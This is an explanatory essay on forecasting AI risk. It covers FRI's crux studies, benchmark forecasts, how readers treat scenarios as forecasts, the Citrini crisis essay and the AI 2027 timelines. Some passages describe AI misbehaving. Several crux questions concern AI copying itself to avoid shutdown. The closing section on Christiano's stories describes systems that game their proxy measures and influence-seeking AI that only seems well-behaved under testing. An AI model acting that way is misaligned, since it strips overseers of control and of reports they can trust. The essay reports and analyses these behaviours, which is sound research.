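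Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

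### How to calculate what a question is worth

The collaboration's main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. FRI compared candidate questions by their *value of information*, which depends on how likely a forecaster thinks an event is and how much the event would change her estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happened. Her present estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If the event does not happen, she should therefore lower her estimate to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

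The calculation measures her uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when she is certain and highest at 50%:

1. Her uncertainty now is H(0.20) = 0.500.
2. If the event happens it will be H(0.28) = 0.593, and if not, H(0.157) = 0.435.
3. Her expected uncertainty once she knows the answer is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490.
4. The question is worth the difference, 0.010, which is about 2% of the uncertainty she started with.

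A perfect oracle would remove all of Alice's uncertainty and score 100%. Her 2% is low on that scale, but it was about typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

An alarming event can score low because hardly anyone expects it. The median sceptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two incidents by 2030 with a large and growing number of deaths, but gave such incidents only a 0.25% chance. Sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how far they could expect to move on any question. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

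A second measure, *value of discrimination*, estimates how much closer two people's forecasts would be once they knew the answer to a question. Suppose Alice now puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% after an AI-driven economic explosion and under 1% without one. They disagree only about how likely the explosion is, so learning whether it happens would remove almost all of the gap between their forecasts. The answers to other questions can widen the gap between two people's forecasts.

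### The best cruxes and how little they explained

Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour each on four more. The table gives the median score in each group, as a percentage of what an oracle would score. The growth question runs to 2070 and the others to 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
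|---|---|---|
| Does the economy grow by more than 15% in a year? | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Do respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Do major powers declare war on each other? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Does METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Do superforecasters change their minds about AI risk? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
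| Do technologies that could cause extinction come closer? | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Does the government require tests before an AI model's release? | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The METR question was one of the few that mattered to both sides. Sceptics gave a yes only a 1% chance, but it would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group gave a yes a 25% chance and would have worried somewhat less after a no. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The question most informative to each participant did better, at 5% of an oracle's value for the median concerned participant and nearly 10% for the median sceptic, but that question differed from person to person.

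Each group's high-scoring questions included one about whether people the group trusted would change their minds. Including it is reasonable, since those people would presumably have a reason to, but it gives an outsider little to look for because nobody has said what that reason would be.

The concerned group gave compulsory testing an 80% chance, and the sceptics gave it 10%. Rival groups rarely differ so much about a near-term event, so whether it happened would be good evidence about which group understands AI policy better. But the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe either way. A question on which two groups differ sharply may therefore not help resolve their main disagreement.

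Some cruxes may have scored low because the two sides pictured different events. On the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned participant may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria, and so see no reason to change her estimate.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked how several answers together would change people's minds, which the collaboration had not done. For the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The interviewee then named an event, usually by 2030, that would change this estimate,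 and a later event that would change it again. The result was a tree of events with a probability on each branch.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the earlier collaboration, scored a shortlist of 13 against ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions, and the interview questions that resolve by 2030 scored nine times as high as the popular ones on average. Nearly half of the platforms' AI questions were about how fast the technology would advance. Only 7% were about harm, compared with 20% of the interview questions.

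The highest-scoring question, at 6.3% of an oracle's value, was whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths by 2050 and experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. The second, at 3.6%, was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

With only eight respondents, one person could decide the ranking. On the question about people being shut out, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of AI risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question therefore had 25% of an oracle's value for this person, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues warn against giving the individual ratings much weight. The finding that interviews produce better questions than popularity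 does is more secure, although it relies on scores from the same eight people.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions. If all four of the superforecasters' own warning signs appeared, their average estimate of the chance of extinction would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. That is still below the 17% that the experts in the study averaged at the start.

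The superforecasters' average had been 0.25% in July 2023. It rose mainly because two of them had raised their estimates by spring 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the four questions had resolved by then. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news about AI, or thinking through the combinations, may have prompted the changes.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter or posts of its organiser, AI Digest. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

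| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
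| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most benchmarks but were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% before the survey closed, which made the FrontierMath forecast easier for some of them. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double what they expected, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old, and the public was much less worried than the forecasters expected. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

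People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI offers an explanation, using the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. The two disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about AGI.

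FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel looks further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys it every month, and its questions also go to superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI had already passed many of the levels forecast for the end of 2026:

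- Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32%, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, his forecast of 23% was well above average. AI had scored 53% a year early.
- Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours, which it did in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year between them, and the two were earning $100 billion a year by July.

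Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Todd notes that formal validation may take years, but by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. He had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

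Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, and most of his examples concern benchmarks or revenue. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore a fair summary of forecasts about AI's capabilities and revenue, but not of forecasts about its economic effects.

Forecasts also depend a good deal on who takes part. AI Digest's respondents correctly forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, most of FRI's panel expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. One year of forecasts can't show that AI Digest's respondents, a self-selected group of enthusiasts, are generally better forecasters, but it would be a mistake to treat either group's median as the view of forecasters as a whole.

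### Why benchmark errors need not carry over to catastrophe

Benchmark results in mathematics and coding, which superforecasters predicted badly, bear mainly on how soon AI becomes very powerful. A catastrophe by 2100 presumably also requires that AI then do enormous harm, so those errors are a limited guide to how far to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Dividing their 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 90% gives roughly a 0.13% chance if powerful AI arrives, and the same calculation for the concerned group gives about 23%. These figures are rough, since they combine medians from different questions, but they show that complete certainty about powerful AI would hardly have raised the typical sceptic's estimate.

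The forecasts on individual capabilities fit this reading. Sceptics gave AI a 70% chance of reaching a coding milestone by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 65%, and a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems, compared with 10%. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have stayed at 0.12% whatever happened in coding, and would have risen only from 0.10% to 0.12% if AI had solved the mathematical problems. Someone could therefore have expected the achievements of 2026 and still been a sceptic.

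Even so, sceptics have some reason to reconsider. They gave a 30% chance to very bad outcomes over a thousand years and didn't expect AI to overtake human influence until 2450. If AI is developing much faster than they thought, some of the danger they expected in later centuries may come in this one, and governments and researchers have less time to prepare. If the sceptics' errors came from a general assumption that the world changes slowly, their low estimates of extinction rest on the same assumption. Those who underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026 should check whether their estimates for 2100 depend on that reasoning, though the errors alone don't determine what the new estimates should be.

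### What a tournament cannot reward or measure

Tournament organisers cannot pay forecasters for accuracy about 2100, because most of the forecasters will be dead by then, and nobody could be paid if humanity were extinct. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve much sooner. In one long-running superforecasting project, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days.

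Even the final outcome might provide little evidence about which group was right. If the world reaches 2101 without an existential catastrophe, the likelihood ratio will favour the sceptics by only 1.25, because they gave this outcome 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. A reader who started out thinking the two views equally likely would then give the sceptics' view a probability of 56%. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

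Telling good forecasters from slightly worse ones also takes many questions. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score averages 0.01 lower per question, but luck typically shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.09. Her expected advantage would be twice the typical effect of luck on the average difference only after roughly 340 independent questions. The 2022 tournament has 38 answers so far, and not all of them are independent.

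Resolution criteria can also leave out much of what people care about. One concerned participant in the 2023 collaboration lowered his estimate of existential catastrophe because he had come to think AI was more likely to take control without killing nearly everyone. A takeover that people survive did not count under the question's criteria, so his lower estimate was hardly reassuring. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, which left the question without an answer, though AI's power to persuade mattered as much as before.

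### Automated question writing

Writing good forecasting questions is slow. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews and a team of writers to produce 75 questions, and they suggest that language models could do some of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives news articles and company forecasts to AI agents, which search the web, propose questions and write resolution criteria. Other agents reject any question that looks trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle. The system kept 1,499 questions from about 14,000 drafts. All of those kept were due to resolve between October and December 2025, and AI agents later looked up the answers.

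A human forecaster checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Outside experts accepted only about three-quarters of a sample and rejected most of the others as trivial or uninteresting. Performance on the questions did depend on ability, since stronger AI models scored better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash (lower is better).

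Automation could therefore supply the hundreds of questions that a reliable comparison of forecasters needs, but it doesn't shorten the wait for long-run questions to resolve. All 1,499 questions resolved within about three months, and because they came largely from the news, most were about regulation, courts, markets and diplomacy. Bosse and colleagues wanted clear, difficult, consequential and varied questions, but did not select them by how much an answer would change someone's view of a more distant event. For AI risk, a better use of the system might be to write many versions of the few questions that scored well in FRI's studies. Sceptics and concerned forecasters would learn more from a hundred questions about different ways an AI might evade shutdown, with criteria both groups had approved, than from another thousand about the next month's news.

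## How readers come to treat a scenario as a forecast

Unlike people answering a forecasting question, who know that they are forecasting, readers of a scenario often assign it a probability without noticing, even if the author told them not to.

### Experiments on imagined futures

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). The second event can't be more likely, since it is only one way for the first to happen, but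 the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break.

None of the forecasters saw both versions, and a person who reads a single scenario likewise has no other version to compare it with. People make fewer such mistakes when they count cases. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. A reader might therefore judge a scenario better by asking in how many of 100 possible futures it would come true.

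Simply imagining an event can make it seem likelier. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reports an experiment he ran before the 1976 presidential election. He asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

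Imagining a scenario can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, had some householders listen to a description of cable television and others imagine using it themselves. About 47% of those who imagined using it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who heard the description.

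The effect reverses when an event is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. So a scenario writer who makes a strange future easy to picture may make it seem more probable without offering any evidence.

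Tetlock tested experts in the same way. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists worked through several possible futures for Canada and Japan, including one in which Quebec left Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert starts with a 70% chance that Quebec stays and a 30% chance that it leaves. She thinks through several ways it could leave, finds each one plausible, and raises that chance to 50%. If she doesn't lower the other figure, her total is 120%. Dividing both figures by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but her chance of secession has still risen from 30% to about 42%, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec.

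The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, were more affected than the rest, even though they were usually better forecasters. So an open mind doesn't protect people against this mistake and may make it worse.

These experiments used a sentence or a short exercise, and mostly measured judgments soon afterwards. They give good reason to expect that readers will overestimate the probability of a long, detailed AI scenario, but they don't show by how much or for how long.

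### When scenarios improve judgment

Scenarios can correct a different mistake, overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some unknown number, the range is usually far too narrow. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked in Shell's planning group, asked business students for such ranges before and after they worked through scenarios. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he reports that the ranges generally became wider, although scenarios that were too extreme could have the opposite effect. He argued that scenarios counteract overconfidence by using another bias, our tendency to find coherent stories convincing.

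Schoemaker's result is compatible with Tetlock's. In both, people came to see more outcomes as possible. That helps someone estimating next year's oil price who has considered too narrow a range of prices, but it harms someone dividing 100% among a fixed set of futures if she raises the probability of some without lowering the others.

In its first year, the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught them to think of more possible futures, use decision trees and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), both improved accuracy, but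 probability training improved it more. The project kept probability training in later years. The training took about an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

This was a fair test of scenarios as a way to forecast events a few months ahead, where past frequencies are often available. It is weaker evidence about events with no close precedent. The participants also made their own scenarios and had been warned about the typical mistakes, whereas the public usually reads one finished story by someone else.

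### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini describes it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak of October 2026. Workers' share of national output has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

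The crisis happens because AI works too well:

1. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and make larger profits.
2. They spend the savings on more AI, which allows them to cut more jobs.
3. The people who lost their jobs spend less, so other companies earn less and cut costs in the same way.
4. Software companies default on their loans, and some of the losses fall on life insurers.
5. Well-paid borrowers with excellent credit records begin to miss mortgage payments.

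The essay calls the first three steps a loop with "no natural brake". It names real companies and supports the story with invented news headlines. One, dated September 2027 and attributed to the *Financial Times*, reports that the software company Zendesk is in trouble over a $5 billion loan. Details like this give readers causes that are easy to picture, and such causes made unlikely events seem more likely in the experiments.

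The essay returns to the present at the end, where Citrini says it is certain that some of these events won't happen. But it is "equally certain" that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate, and it expects human intelligence to lose some of its market value. Citrini therefore disclaims the essay's dates and figures but still forecasts the general direction.

Some journalists dropped the disclaimer. The next day, Invezz published *Citrini research* (2026) under the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls the essay speculative fiction but also writes that it "predicts a bloodbath" in private lending. FXStreet (2026) was more careful and described the essay as hypothetical rather than a forecast.

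### How much of the market's fall was due to the essay

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Linas writes in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that IBM lost nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR 9%, and that 16 million people read the essay on X. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's fall "may have been" the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

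The evidence supports only the claim that the essay partly caused the sell-off. FXStreet reports that traders cited the essay as the trigger for the selling, which began in mid-afternoon in London, when New York opens. That timing fits the essay, but it fits any other weekend news equally well. Investors were also reacting to new tariffs that President Trump had announced after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. Anthropic announced the same day that its Claude model could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of IBM's 13% fall to the essay.

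A better estimate would compare companies the essay names with similar companies it doesn't, hour by hour as the essay spread. Even that would miss any general fall in the market, because it would measure only the effect on the named companies relative to the others.

Even if the essay caused the whole 1% fall, investors needn't have believed it. Thinking a very bad outcome slightly more likely could have moved prices as much as panic would. In the story, the index rises to nearly 8,000 and then falls 38% to about 5,000, roughly 28% below its February 2026 level. Raising the probability of such an outcome by about 3.6 percentage points would justify a 1% fall, because 0.036 × 28% ≈ 1%.

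Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. The play announced several times that it was fiction, but Krugman says it still made thousands of listeners flee their homes. Later historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The press may have exaggerated the scenario's effect on the market too, since a fictional story that frightens the whole country makes better news than a market that fell for several reasons.

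### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Within days, Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, published a reply, which Lichtenberg summarises. Flight mocked the idea that anyone could learn the future of employment from a hypothetical story when economists can hardly forecast job growth two months ahead. He was treating the essay as a confident forecast, despite its disclaimer that it wasn't one.

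His data on the present are also weak evidence against the story. Advertised jobs for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year and daily use of AI at work was stable, whereas the story has the first layoffs begin in early 2026. But in the story the economy as a whole still looks healthy through 2026 and the crash comes in November 2027, so someone who believed it would not have expected the job figures to collapse by February 2026.

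Flight's arguments about the mechanism are better, because they apply whether or not the story is a forecast. One identifies a limit that the story leaves out. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once AI costs more than a person for a given task, companies will stop replacing people in that task. This limit is real, but how soon it applies depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, which Flight doesn't establish.

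Another argument is that if AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and profits rise. Total demand would then collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of AI neither spent nor invested their gains. In the essay, companies put their profits into more computing power, which is itself spending, so the essay needs a better explanation of why demand falls so far. Lichtenberg partly defends the essay by noting that in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. That precedent supports the worry that workers may not share in the gains, but not the prediction of a crash.

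*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, Bloch's reply, copies the original story's form and disclaimer but ends well. Reading both should make it harder to mistake either one for the expected future. But Tetlock's results suggest that readers may find both stories convincing and give each too high a probability.

### What the prediction market measures

The essay gave no probability for its crisis, but a prediction market soon did. On 25 February Kalshi opened a contract on the "Citrini scenario". The contract pays out if at least three of five conditions are met before July 2028. The table compares these conditions with the essay and the 2007–09 financial crisis.

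| Condition | In the essay | In 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | Met: 10.2% | Not met: it peaked at 10.0% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract opened | Narrowly missed: about 28% | Met: it fell by 57% from its peak |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities | Met: 11% in San Francisco | Met, in Phoenix among others |
| Labour's share of national income below 50% | Met: 46% | Not met |
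| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | No figure given | Met in 2009 |

The contract turns a vague question into one that can be settled with official statistics. The essay's story meets exactly three conditions, the minimum for the contract to pay out. But none of the conditions mentions AI. The crisis of 2007–09 also meets three of them, so an ordinary banking crisis could count as the "Citrini scenario". AI could also put millions of people out of work while share prices rose and unemployment stayed at 8%, and the contract would pay nothing.

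The condition on labour's share is also easier to meet than the essay suggests. In the story, the share falls by ten percentage points. But the contract uses labour's share of gross domestic income, and on the usual official measure employees' pay was already only slightly more than half of that, so a modest fall would be enough.

A "yes" contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so people often read its price as a probability. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) put the price at 29 cents on 14 June, and Solflare's page of the same title, copied at about the same time, shows 31%. These figures look high, because American unemployment has been above 10% in only two periods since 1948 (1982–83 and 2020), and the contract requires either that and two other extreme events, or three other extreme events instead.

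The price may exceed the probability because the contract works as insurance. It pays when many people have lost their jobs and savings, which is when an extra dollar is most useful. Suppose buyers value a dollar in such a slump 1.5 times as much as a dollar in normal times. A 29-cent price implies odds of 0.29 / 0.71 = 0.41. Dividing by 1.5 gives odds of 0.27, or a probability of about 21%. A seller who thinks the true figure is lower still can profit by betting against the event, but she has to tie up her money for up to two years. Few people seem to have done so. Octagon AI reports less than $1,000 of trading on one day in June, although its page is machine-generated and its figures for total trading contradict one another.

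The price is therefore a rough estimate of how worried some traders are about a severe slump by mid-2028. A contract about the essay's mechanism would need another condition, such as unemployment rising faster among office workers than among builders and factory workers. In most recessions builders and factory workers lose their jobs first, so this condition would help distinguish an AI crisis from an ordinary one.

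### The year in *AI 2027*'s title

*AI 2027* gave the date its writers thought most likely, but many readers took the year in the title as a promise. In late 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now tended to say "around 2030". In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported on the project's new forecasts under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

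Part of the apparent delay came from comparing a forecaster's most likely year with her median year. Suppose she gives superhuman AI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 13% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2030. If she publishes a story set in 2027 and later says "around 2030", she will seem to have moved her forecast back three years even though her probabilities haven't changed.

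Critics were right that the writers' median forecasts moved later during 2025, though they often exaggerated by how much. The forecast moved earlier again in 2026, which counts against reading the first revision as an admission of defeat.

In November 2025 the writers added a note to the scenario's website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive and that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. In January 2026 they published a longer explanation, in which they complained of substantial errors in the press coverage. The note is clear, but it came more than seven months after the scenario, and most people who had heard of *AI 2027* would never see it. The writers are partly responsible for the confusion because they put a single year in the title, which is the part of the forecast that people remember. A subtitle giving the chance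 that the story's main events would happen by the end of 2027 would have prevented much of this confusion.

### Forecasts that change the future

A published scenario can affect the events it describes, an effect called *reflexivity*. This influence can make the scenario look wrong or help it come true.

A warning is hard to judge once people have acted on it, as the "millennium bug" shows. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared widespread failures when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. This could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests some exaggeration. But those countries relied less on old computer systems and used software that companies elsewhere had already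 repaired, which could also explain why they had so few failures.

Predictions of a race can speed it up. In the late 1950s, American analysts warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". In September 1961, an American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers between 10 and 25. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force.

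Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages governments to cut corners on safety. *AI 2027* describes such a race, and in one of its endings the race leads to human extinction. A politician could still accept that China is only months behind and conclude that America should go faster. The scenario's readers include people who can influence what happens next, such as Vice-President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it.

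A public forecast can be accurate even if it changes the outcome it predicts. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can, in principle, publish a prediction that stays correct after voters react to it, provided that their reaction changes smoothly with the prediction. The same reasoning applies to a published probability. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if no forecast is published, and publishing a probability x changes the real probability to 0.6 − 0.5x. If a forecaster publishes 60%, people take precautions and the real probability drops to 30%, so her forecast is wrong. A forecast of 40% would be correct, because the real probability would then be 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 40%.

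If publicity makes a race likelier, so that its real probability is 0.2 + 0.6x when she publishes a forecast of x, the only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But publishing that forecast would make the world much more dangerous, since the race would have had only a 20% chance if she had said nothing.

Nobody knows these formulas in practice, but they show why accuracy and usefulness can conflict. In the disaster example, a forecaster who wants to save the most lives should announce that disaster is certain, since that reduces its real probability to 10%. This works only while people believe her, and they will stop trusting her if they discover the exaggeration.

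It is more honest to make conditional forecasts. Someone who fears mass unemployment could estimate its probability if governments do nothing, and separately if they pay displaced workers an income. If governments do pay, the first forecast no longer applies and doesn't count as a miss. Citrini wrote that society still had time to be "proactive". If governments act and no crisis follows, the Kalshi contract will resolve to "no", and that result alone won't show whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent the crisis.

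### Influence without accountability

Critics can fairly complain that the disclaimer on the essay's first page lets its writers take credit if the American economy collapses in 2028 and avoid blame if it doesn't. They also gain from the attention, since Citrini sells subscriptions to its investment research. None of this shows that they were insincere, and some of the attention was unwelcome. They later mentioned receiving death threats over their hypothetical scenarios. But they could expect people to repeat the essay's precise figures more often than its caveats.

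The argument for publishing such scenarios is that somebody has to describe unlikely dangers. If there is a 5% chance of a crisis that puts one worker in ten out of a job, banks and governments should think about it, and they can't do so until someone explains how it could happen. If authors could publish only what they expect, readers would be left with the kind of comfortable forecasts that failed Shell's managers. Citrini said its purpose was to leave readers better prepared for improbable but very bad outcomes.

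This reply justifies writing the scenario but not leaving out the probability. An author who believes a crisis has a 5% chance can say so and still explain it in detail. Someone deciding how much of her savings to move needs to know whether the author means 5% or 40%, and "not a prediction" could mean either. If the author can't choose a figure, a range such as "between 2% and 20%" would still rule out many possibilities, and readers could check the author's ranges against what happens over many scenarios.

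Some authors reasonably fear that a probability will look more precise than it is, as scenario planners have argued since Wack, or that readers will ignore a danger rated at 5%. But when the essay left out a probability, people supplied one anyway. Strangers were betting on its scenario within three days of publication, and the probability they arrived at was for a slump that needn't involve AI.

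## Broad threat narratives and what they are for

Citrini gave no probability for its crisis, but it gave dates and figures that Kalshi could turn into a contract. Nobody could do that with *What failure looks like* or *Gradual Disempowerment*, two well-known threat narratives about how people might lose control of the future to AI.

### Christiano's two stories

In March 2019 Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a blog post about what might happen if nobody learns to build AI systems that try to do what their makers intend. It tells two stories in which the world adopts AI widely before things go wrong. Christiano thought real failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly seizes power.

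One story, "going out with a whimper", is about measurement:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can find out which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether her winning would help create the society Bob wants.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets better at measurable goals much faster than at other goals.
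3. People give AI systems stand-ins for what they want, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes. In time the systems raise profits by manipulating customers and cut reported crime by suppressing complaints.
4. For a while people notice this and correct the measures. Eventually the job becomes too complicated, and they hand it to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own.
5. Human reasoning can no longer compete, and people lose their influence over where society is going.

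The other story, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because that is how it would gain influence. Testing whether systems seem well-behaved may only reward those that are good at seeming so. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, after which people couldn't get rid of the systems.

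Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds it "very plausible" that this would happen by default, and less likely but still possible that it would happen almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. One reason for hope, he says, is that developers change their systems gradually, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to gain by seeking influence.

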